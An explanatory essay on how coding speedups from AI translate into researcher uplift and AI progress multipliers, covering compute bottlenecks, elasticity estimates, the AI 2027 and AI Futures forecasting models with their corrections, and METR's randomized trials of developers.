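Suppose an office assistant spends ten hours a week on a group of writing tasks, all of it on letters that AI can't speed up. With AI, the assistant spends eight hours on letters and two on ten memos, each of which takes twelve minutes instead of an hour by hand. Every AI conversation about a memo shows a 5x speedup, and the group still takes ten hours a week, so a calculation based on those two figures treats the whole group as 5x as productive. But the uplift on the assistant's old tasks is zero. The memos are worth at least the two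 hours of letters they replaced, because the assistant chose to write them instead, and at most ten hours of letters, because the assistant didn't write them when they took that long. If an hour of letters is always worth the same, the group's value has risen by between 0% and 80%, compared with the 400% that a 5x speedup implies.

The follow-up's different elasticities don't solve this problem, because they apply to substitution between O*NET tasks, and the follow-up still assumes one speedup for everything within each task. Conversations alone can't solve it either, because they contain no record of the letters. To correct the estimate, researchers would need to know what people did within each group before they had AI, and how much of that work AI now speeds up.

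## How bottlenecks and computing power limit the gain

Getting from coding uplift to the pace of research takes two steps. The first, from coding uplift to researcher uplift, depends on how well extra code can substitute for a researcher's other work. The second, from researcher uplift to a whole laboratory's progress multiplier, depends largely on computing power.

### From coding uplift to researcher uplift

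The most cautious formula is Amdahl's law, originally a rule for how much a computer gains when engineers speed up only part of its work:

researcher uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of working time that coding took before AI, and s is the coding uplift. If coding took half the time (p = 0.5) and becomes 8x as fast (s = 8), the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.5625 of the old time, so the overall uplift is 1.78x. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the job would remain, so the overall uplift cannot exceed 2x.

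Under this law, a small gain on the slow part of the job can increase overall speed more than a much larger gain on the fast part. If AI also makes the non-coding half 1.3x as fast, researcher uplift rises from 1.78x to 2.24x, which is more than instantaneous coding alone would achieve.

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. Researchers are usually more flexible than that. Someone who can write code cheaply might program five versions of an idea and test them all, instead of spending a week working out which is best. The Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics, allows for some of this:

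research output = (code)^p × (other work)^(1 − p)

researcher uplift = s^p

If researchers spend half their time on coding and get an 8x coding uplift, researcher uplift is √8, or 2.83x. This formula puts no ceiling on the gain, but doubling the amount of code raises output by only 41%.

The result depends heavily on p. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite uncertain about it. With the same coding uplift, setting p to 30% gives 1.87x and setting it to 70% gives 4.29x. He uses the formula to infer researcher uplift from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

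Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas are both special cases of the constant-elasticity form:

researcher uplift = (p × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − p)^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and s = 8.

| σ | Assumption | Researcher uplift | Share of time on coding afterwards | Uplift if coding took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
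| 0 | Fixed proportions (Amdahl) | 1.78x | 11% | 2x |
| 0.5 | Code replaces other work poorly | 2.18x | 26% | 4x |
| 1 | Time shares stay the same (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83x | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | Code replaces other work well | 4.5x | 89% | no limit |
| infinite | Code replaces other work perfectly | 8x | 100% | no limit |

The same 8x coding uplift is therefore compatible with a researcher uplift anywhere from 1.78x to 8x. Time records could narrow this range because, as Cunningham points out, one can calculate the elasticity from the share of time spent on a task before and after AI. If researchers whose coding became 8x as fast went from spending half their time on it to about a quarter, σ would be around 0.5. This calculation works only if researchers divide their time sensibly. Cunningham also warns that assuming a constant elasticity is riskier when the time savings are large, because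 people may substitute differently once a task takes very little time.

For σ below 1, the ceiling depends on what share of the work AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. At the paper's baseline elasticity between tasks of 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most 5.9x if AI could do half of the tasks, and at most about 370x if it could do 90% of them.

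These ceilings are very uncertain. Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the economy, and such models draw partly on estimates of how well machines replace workers in general. He considers values from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, that range puts the ceiling anywhere from 10 times to several hundred thousand times, so the possible speedup could vary enormously even if humans are still the bottleneck.

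### Adding computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training and running models, which takes chips. Faster researchers think of more experiments, but their laboratory can't run them all without more chips. Researchers in other sciences face different delays, such as waiting for cells to grow or following patients in a clinical trial.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough rule for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

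software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the researchers work, and compute means computing power for experiments, both relative to a baseline of 1. The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that a laboratory whose researchers worked X times as fast, with X times as much compute, would progress X times as fast. The rule describes the pace of progress at one moment and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

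Holding compute at 1, much as the AI 2027 definition does, isolates the effect of AI. The progress multiplier is then researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83x gives a progress multiplier of 1.77x, and doubling the pace of software progress requires an uplift of 2^(1 / 0.55), or about 3.5x.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds a labour exponent of either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. Doubling software progress would take an uplift of 2.7x with an exponent of 0.7 and 10x with 0.3.

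Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole is harder, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute:

AI progress multiplier = 2/3 × software multiplier + 1/3

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a software multiplier of 2.5x, which in turn requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3x. This is why Kwa and Greenblatt give different figures for the uplift at which Anthropic would reach its threshold of a 2x acceleration. Kwa applies the rule to research alone and gets 3.5x, while Greenblatt also counts progress from training compute and gets around 5x.

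Together, the two steps convert an 8x coding uplift into a researcher uplift of 2.83x, a software multiplier of 1.77x and an overall multiplier of about 1.5x. If Amdahl's law holds for the first step, the overall multiplier is only 1.25x.

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress are higher. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x, since its staff had reported about 4x. With Greenblatt's two-thirds split, labour exponents between 0.7 and 0.3 give a requirement of 3.7x to 21x, a range that easily includes 8x. A requirement of 40x is far above that range and would imply a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the 40x figure, though he allows that the staff survey may have measured something looser than working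 speed. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

Research budgets provide a check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory buys its inputs in the most cost-effective mix, each input's exponent equals its share of the research budget. If the labour exponent were 0.55 but salaries took only a third of the budget, an extra dollar spent on staff would add about 2.5 times as much progress as an extra dollar spent on compute, and the laboratory should keep hiring until the two returns were equal. A budget that stays at one third salaries therefore suggests a labour exponent near one third.

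One estimate puts research salaries at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Taken at face value, this would mean that doubling software progress takes an 8x researcher uplift. But that cost includes the final training run, which is not an input to research, so the labour share of research spending alone is probably higher. Companies may also be unable to buy all the chips or hire all the people they want at current prices. The evidence fits Greenblatt's range but doesn't favour the middle of it.

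Progress can accelerate quickly even when the multiplier from AI is modest, because compute is growing too. Kwa notes that compute is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's rule raises research input about 1.6x a year (3^0.45). If compute grew 8x in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, software progress would be 5.1x as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI would contribute a factor of 2 to this speedup, and the added compute would contribute a factor of 2.5.

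### Can labour make up for scarce compute?

Greenblatt's rule has the Cobb-Douglas form, so enough labour can compensate for any shortage of chips. Critics doubt this. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research organisation Epoch AI, which argued that if experiments and insight are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but cited a figure of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing.

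With Greenblatt's weights and a fixed amount of compute, the constant-elasticity form for a laboratory is:

progress multiplier = (0.55 × U^ρ + 0.45)^(1 / ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

U is researcher uplift, and σ is now the elasticity between labour and compute. The exponents differ from those in the earlier formula because a researcher can move hours between tasks, while the laboratory's number of chips is fixed.

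| σ between labour and compute | Multiplier at 2.83x researcher uplift | Multiplier at 100x | Multiplier with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.55x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.7 | 1.67x | 4.5x | 6.4x |
| 1 | 1.77x | 12.6x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.92x | 41x | no limit |

The elasticity hardly matters at an uplift of 2.83x unless it is close to zero, but it makes an enormous difference at 100x. People who disagree strongly about what happens after full automation can therefore still roughly agree on today's multiplier, so measuring it will do little to settle their disagreement.

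A low elasticity also limits the gain from extra compute. At 0.7, a laboratory with unlimited chips and its present staff would progress at most about 4x as fast. If that seems too low given how much AI research has gained from larger computers, that is a reason to doubt that 0.7 holds over such large changes. Greenblatt trusts his rule only for increases of less than about 30x.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, and if companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is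 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per researcher.

But this model treats every unit of compute as equally useful for research, however large the newest AI models are. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the newest models, and those experiments take more compute as models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

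The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second version estimates the effect of an input that never varies. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may not divide compute into the same categories, and assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But when estimates for a single year differ this much, it is hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

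The first version's estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would mean that the gain from unlimited labour has a ceiling.

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the same improvements also make the newest models more powerful and experiments have to grow to match them.

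Automated researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu include this factor but assume it stays constant. If AI systems become much better than people at predicting large results from small ones, extra labour would ease the bottleneck even when experiments and labour are strict complements. Whether AI systems will become that much better is probably the most important open question in this dispute, and it can't be answered from past spending by companies staffed with humans.

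In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say they think the data and assumptions on both sides are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

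The survey would need unusually precise answers. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling labour alone raises progress 1.46x if the elasticity is 1 and 1.38x if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the labour would make the difference clearer (3.5x versus 2.0x), but few managers have seen an increase that large.

Compute also limits the amount of AI labour, because AI researchers run on chips. In Tadepalli's model, total research capacity can never exceed the human researchers plus the AI workers that the available chips can run. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 3,000 more, research capacity can rise at most 4x, even if AI can do every task. Reducing the compute each AI worker needs raises this limit, but teaching AI new tasks doesn't. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, the compute needed to run AI constrains a self-sustaining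 acceleration more tightly than the range of tasks AI can do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether experiments would be an even tighter constraint.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

The 3.5x in Greenblatt's rule refers to serial labour acceleration, meaning the same people working faster. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company's staff would have to be to do as well without AI, if the new staff were as skilled and knowledgeable as the existing staff. Greenblatt thinks a given parallel figure is worth much less than the same serial figure.

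Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, and each result determines the design of the next. Every round takes a week of planning and a week of computing, so the project lasts 20 weeks. Researchers who work 4x as fast finish in 12.5 weeks. A team four times as large still has to wait for each result before planning the next experiment, and it can't easily split a week of planning among its members. The extra staff could start other projects, but these would compete for the same chips, and some would duplicate one another.

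Growth models usually represent such losses with an exponent below 1 on research effort. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, four times the effort would double the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty of this kind, and so does Tadepalli. Neither paper estimates it separately, and both apply it to research effort as a whole, so they can't show how many extra researchers equal one who works twice as fast.

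The distinction matters for AI because AI can both speed up work and add workers. An agent that writes a script in two minutes shortens the wait for the next experiment, while fifty agents working at once are more like a larger staff. If AI helps as much as having ten times the staff, and that helps only as much as the existing staff working 3x as fast, Greenblatt's rule gives a software multiplier of 1.8x. Putting 10x into the formula instead would give 3.5x. The slow company that Greenblatt and Lifland imagine has both fewer researchers and less time, so intuitions about it don't show how much each matters.

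Even very fast researchers would have to wait for new AI models to train. Forethought lists the months it can take to train each new generation of AI as a separate obstacle from the shortage of chips for experiments, though better algorithms could shorten the training too.

Greenblatt also warns against converting the share of work that AI does into a speedup. If AI does 90% of the work, people may still need more than a tenth of the time, which would make the speedup less than 10x. They may spend much of their day learning enough about a project to instruct the AI, and it is unclear whether that counts as their work or the AI's.

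Serial acceleration is also hard to estimate, because employees have to compare their company with one that does different work and judge which achieves more. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research post points out that even very fast humans without AI would write less code than people at normal speed with AI, because writing code by hand would still take a lot of time compared with their other work. They would use their extra speed for something else.

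## Multipliers in forecasting models

The formulas above give the speedup at a single moment. Forecasting models run such formulas forward in time, so that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

Tom Davidson built the forerunner of most current models in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. His model calculates the speedup from the share of tasks AI has taken over and the compute available. With his original settings, the model put human-level AI at around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and newer inputs move the date to around 2030.

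Kokotajlo and Lifland treat diminishing returns much as Davidson does, but they estimate the multiplier directly for four stages of AI capability instead of deriving it from a share of tasks. They assume that a leading company reaches the superhuman coder stage in March 2027 and that training runs don't grow after that.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the company's best engineer, 30x faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are researchers | 5x |
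| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task | 2,000x |

### Building the 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100x as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore listed ways a laboratory could use the faster coding to get more research out of the same chips, and guessed a range for each.

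| Effect of almost free code | Guessed factor |
| --- | --- |
| The laboratory can concentrate its chips on one project at a time | 1.5x to 3x |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Teams waste less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Experiments test more things at once | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| The AI coders are copies of one another and share blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

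The largest factor comes from how laboratories divide their chips. Suppose a team has a fifth of the company's chips. Today, giving it all of them might make it only 1.5x as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If the code took almost no time to write, the team could go nearly 5x as fast, so concentrating chips on the most valuable project would become worthwhile.

Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.8x. The authors' simulation also gave 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x. The product would be 1.9x with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18x with every factor at the top. The simulated interval is narrower because high draws for some factors tend to offset low draws for others. But the same people guessed all five factors, and if they are generally too optimistic, their errors will compound.

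They settled on 5x and called it "just a guess". Their list leaves out the help a superhuman coder would give in choosing experiments, which would raise the figure, and bottlenecks they may not know about, which would lower it.

The conversion rules that Kwa and Greenblatt use give a lower multiplier than the 5x in AI 2027. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a 100x coding uplift gives a researcher uplift of 10x and a software multiplier of 3.5x under Cobb-Douglas, or a software multiplier of about 1.5x under Amdahl's law. Researchers would have to work about 19x as fast to reach 5x by Greenblatt's rule. AI 2027 therefore assumes that faster coding lets a laboratory get considerably more out of its chips than these rules imply.

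### Three estimates for a superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland first tried the same approach for the superhuman AI researcher. They listed further gains, such as 2x to 8x from having many more AI researchers think about which experiments to run, and multiplied them by the earlier 5x. The result was 417x, with a 90% interval from 130x to 1,900x. They thought this was too high and set it aside.

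The new factors multiply to about 83x, but the authors eventually accepted only another 5x for this stage. As they acknowledge, this gap should also reduce confidence in the first 5x. The second list is longer and has wider ranges, so errors have more room to compound, but the same people produced both lists using the same method.

For their next estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that every researcher works 30x as fast but the company gets no more chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. To estimate how much this would slow research, they used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research 1.2x to 2x as fast. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research would go at 60% of its current speed with a tenth of the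 compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier AI research probably needs more compute than the respondents' work.

They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth:

remaining speed = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

The paper gives the answer to this formula as 0.22, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip for 0.26. With 0.22, researchers who work 30x as fast make progress 6.6x as fast, which the paper rounds to 7x. With 0.26, they make progress 7.7x as fast. Correcting the slip would raise the paper's final estimate from 26x to about 29x, a trivial change compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Lowering 60% to 40% matters far more. The same extrapolation gives 14x at 60%, and less than 3x at 20%, the lowest answer in the Slack poll.

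Kokotajlo and Lifland next multiply the 7x by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. They then roughly halve the result because copies of one AI share its blind spots. This gives 26x, with a 90% interval from 8x to 139x.

The factor of 2.5 comes from the authors' survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. Their median answer was 6.25x. Real companies already employ some of their best people, so the authors counted only half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

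A separate March 2024 survey asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies about a similar scenario, with 30 AI copies of each employee working 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to be 1.5x to 20x as fast, with an average of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because they thought about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 to adjust from copies of every employee to copies of the best employees. This gave 24x, with an interval of 5x to 112x.

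The authors were surprised that 26x and 24x came out so close, and chose 25x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include a factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, the estimates are 10.4x and 9.6x, which still agree, but each also includes a large adjustment that the authors chose by judgement. One includes the cut from 60% to 40%, and the other includes the doubling.

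The five employees also estimated the gains from separate sources, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs. Those estimates multiply to about 14x, nearly three times their overall estimate of 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the same kind of discrepancy when their list of factors multiplied to 417x. People may count the same gain more than once, or they may underestimate how quickly moderate factors multiply. Since the 5x for a superhuman coder also comes from multiplying a list of factors, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

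The two largest multipliers depend on estimates from the same eight friends. They estimated that a company of the best researchers would progress 3.25x as fast as one of median researchers through better research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so the 3.25x gain applies twice. This gives roughly 10x, which raises the multiplier from 25x to 250x. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8, which they reduced from a larger figure because returns may diminish.

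They defend this extrapolation by noting that human research taste shows no sign of levelling off at the top. This makes it plausible that AI could surpass the best researchers, but it is weak evidence of how much faster progress would then be on a fixed number of chips. If each step were worth 2x instead of 3.25x, the multiplier for a superintelligent researcher would be 100x.

### From multipliers to dates

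To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each stage would take if humans did all the research with a fixed supply of chips. Their median for getting from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher is 19 years. They assume that the field will have done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches a median researcher, and that humans would need another 5 years to reach the superhuman researcher. That would increase total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next stage requires twice as large a gain in skill, so total effort has to grow by half twice more, to 22.5 years and then to 33.75, which adds about 19 years.

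At a constant 25x, those 19 years of work would take 0.76 years. But the multiplier rises to 250x along the way. If it grows exponentially with the share of the work done (x), then:

multiplier = 25 × 10^x

calendar time = (19 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

This matches the published median of 0.3 years. The first half of the work takes about twelve weeks and the second half less than four. If the multiplier grew exponentially with calendar time instead, the whole stage would take 0.19 years.

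The same calculation reduces the time between the superintelligent researcher and artificial superintelligence from 95 years of human-only research to 0.16 years. The medians for the three stages from the superhuman coder onward add up to more than a century of human-only research, which takes about one year in the forecast.

The simulation draws the human-only times at random but treats the multipliers as exact, a limitation noted in the paper. The paper's interval for the superhuman researcher's multiplier ran from 8x to 139x. If the multiplier started at 8x and still rose tenfold, the 19 human-only years would shrink to eleven months, or to less than three weeks if it started at 139x.

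The human-only time is no more certain, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. It depends on how steeply returns to research diminish, and Davidson's estimates of this are more pessimistic. With returns close to his 2022 estimate, the human-only time rises from 19 years to about 60, and the stage takes eleven months instead of under four.

Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for this stage, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland, but expected it to take a full calendar year. They apparently assumed much lower multipliers, or delays that the model leaves out.

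### The error in the early speedups

A companion forecast for the years before the superhuman coder also interpolated the multiplier exponentially, from about 1.1x in early 2025 to the value for a superhuman coder. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, extended this curve back to 2022 and found that it implied a multiplier of about 0.6x. That would mean AI slowed research by 40% at a time when hardly anyone used it for research. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

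The forecasters conceded the point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They called it a bug and explained that Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus one, which never gives a value below 1x. His value for a superhuman coder in this model was 8.5x, so the two methods give quite different speedups halfway there:

as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06x

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87x

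Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections and improvements, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors replied that models of this kind are still better than unaided intuition, and that errors of this size are normal in a young field. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but readers in mid-2025 were relying on early speedups that its authors had not intended.

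The error hardly affects the later stages. Halfway between 25x and 250x, the two methods give 79x and 78x. Subtracting one matters only when the multiplier is small, as it is in today's evidence.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the progress multiplier from its parts instead of using a guessed value for each stage. In the model, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks as effective compute grows. The model combines human and AI coding into one quantity and takes roughly its square root to account for losses from parallel work. It then combines this coding labour with compute for experiments, at an elasticity of about 0.87, and multiplies the result by the laboratory's research taste.

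Because this elasticity is below 1, the gain from coding alone has a ceiling. The developers' 90% interval for that ceiling runs from about 2x to about 200x. The 5x that AI 2027 assigned to a superhuman coder is well within this range, but the range does not specifically support it.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from the changes to diminishing returns and early speedups described earlier. The interpolation bug explains only about half of the drop in early speedups, and the rest comes from a deliberately more pessimistic method. Another year of the delay came from adding compute for experiments as an input, which the old model left out. The remainder came from slower expected growth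 in compute and staff, and from revised estimates of other inputs.

The multiplier also grows less explosively after full automation in the new model. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before if better research taste were the only source of improvement. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

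The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of the delay. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In this model, an automated coder is an AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Much of the change came from time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. METR's newer data showed these horizons doubling faster than before. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

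### Extrapolating coding uplift

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. In its August 2026 version, the AI Futures Project therefore prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. Its simplest version assumes that the gain above 1x grows exponentially:

months to full coding automation = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is coding uplift today and U is coding uplift at full automation. Kokotajlo combines the 2x uplift today and the five-month doubling time, both mentioned earlier, with a guess of 20x at full automation. The gain (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

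| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at full automation | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |

The starting values in the table cover the evidence that Kokotajlo considered. METR's trial results suggested 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR believes is too low, and staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4x. He also used a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. The choice between 1.2x and 4x shifts the forecast by 20 months because the formula depends on the gain above 1x, which is 15 times as large at 4x as at 1.2x.

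The doubling time is harder to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies the gain over 1x doubled about every two months. The newer model was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

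He argues that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but that this would distort the trend only if the bias had grown. That holds if they exaggerate the gain above 1x by a constant factor, but other kinds of error don't fully cancel. For example, if the true starting value had been 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months. The two surveys also differ in method. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean.

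The 20x figure is a judgement about the multiplier when a company could do without human programmers. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in its median case, but Kokotajlo lowered this because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

One reader of the update objected to using a speedup for this purpose, because a tool that multiplies programmers' output by any factor still produces nothing without programmers. The reader argued that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of speedups. The full model partly addresses this objection by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. But its developers chose a curve for that share that eventually passes 100%, because they think it unrealistic that humans will always be better at some coding task. The model therefore assumes full automation and estimates only when it will happen.

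Under the same conversion rules, a 20x coding uplift gives a researcher uplift of about 4.5x and a software multiplier of about 2.3x. A laboratory could pass this milestone and still be far below the multipliers that AI 2027 assigned to its later stages.

### Why three methods agree

The August version can also use time horizons, or the leading AI company's revenue, to predict when the automated coder will arrive. All three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence, because he guessed the parameters before the group calculated the results.

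The agreement shows that his guesses about three different trends are consistent. A large conflict would have meant that at least one guess was wrong, so the comparison was a check, though a weak one. The same forecaster chose the threshold for each method, and neither revenue nor time horizons have an obvious value at which coding becomes fully automated. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

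Each method finds the level of effective compute at which coding becomes fully automated, and the same model then predicts when AI will reach that level. If that model is wrong about future growth in compute, or about how fast ideas get harder to find, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

Kokotajlo also compares the dates with the pace of AI 2027. He judges that events are unfolding at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. The comparison adds little independent support, because the scenario's own dates came from the group's earlier forecasts.

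The agreement is even less informative about the size of today's multiplier. All three versions take current coding uplift as an input, and an opposite error in the growth rate can offset an error in that input. For example, a 2x uplift whose gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months reaches 20x in 21 months, and so does a 1.2x uplift whose gain doubles every 3.2 months.

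## METR's randomized trials of experienced developers

The forecasts above use an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, and METR has run two randomized trials to measure this. In the first, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. The second pointed towards a speedup, but METR considers the data from that trial unreliable.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years and made 1,500 changes. METR told recruits that it wanted to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research, but the trial measured only programming.

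### How the 2025 trial worked

Each developer first listed real work they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger jobs into pieces of about two hours where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by breaking AI-assisted work into smaller pieces or by writing longer code.

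On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could still use search engines. The trial therefore compared the tools of early 2025 with almost no AI, rather than with older AI. A colleague usually reviewed the code for each finished task, and the developer then made any requested changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

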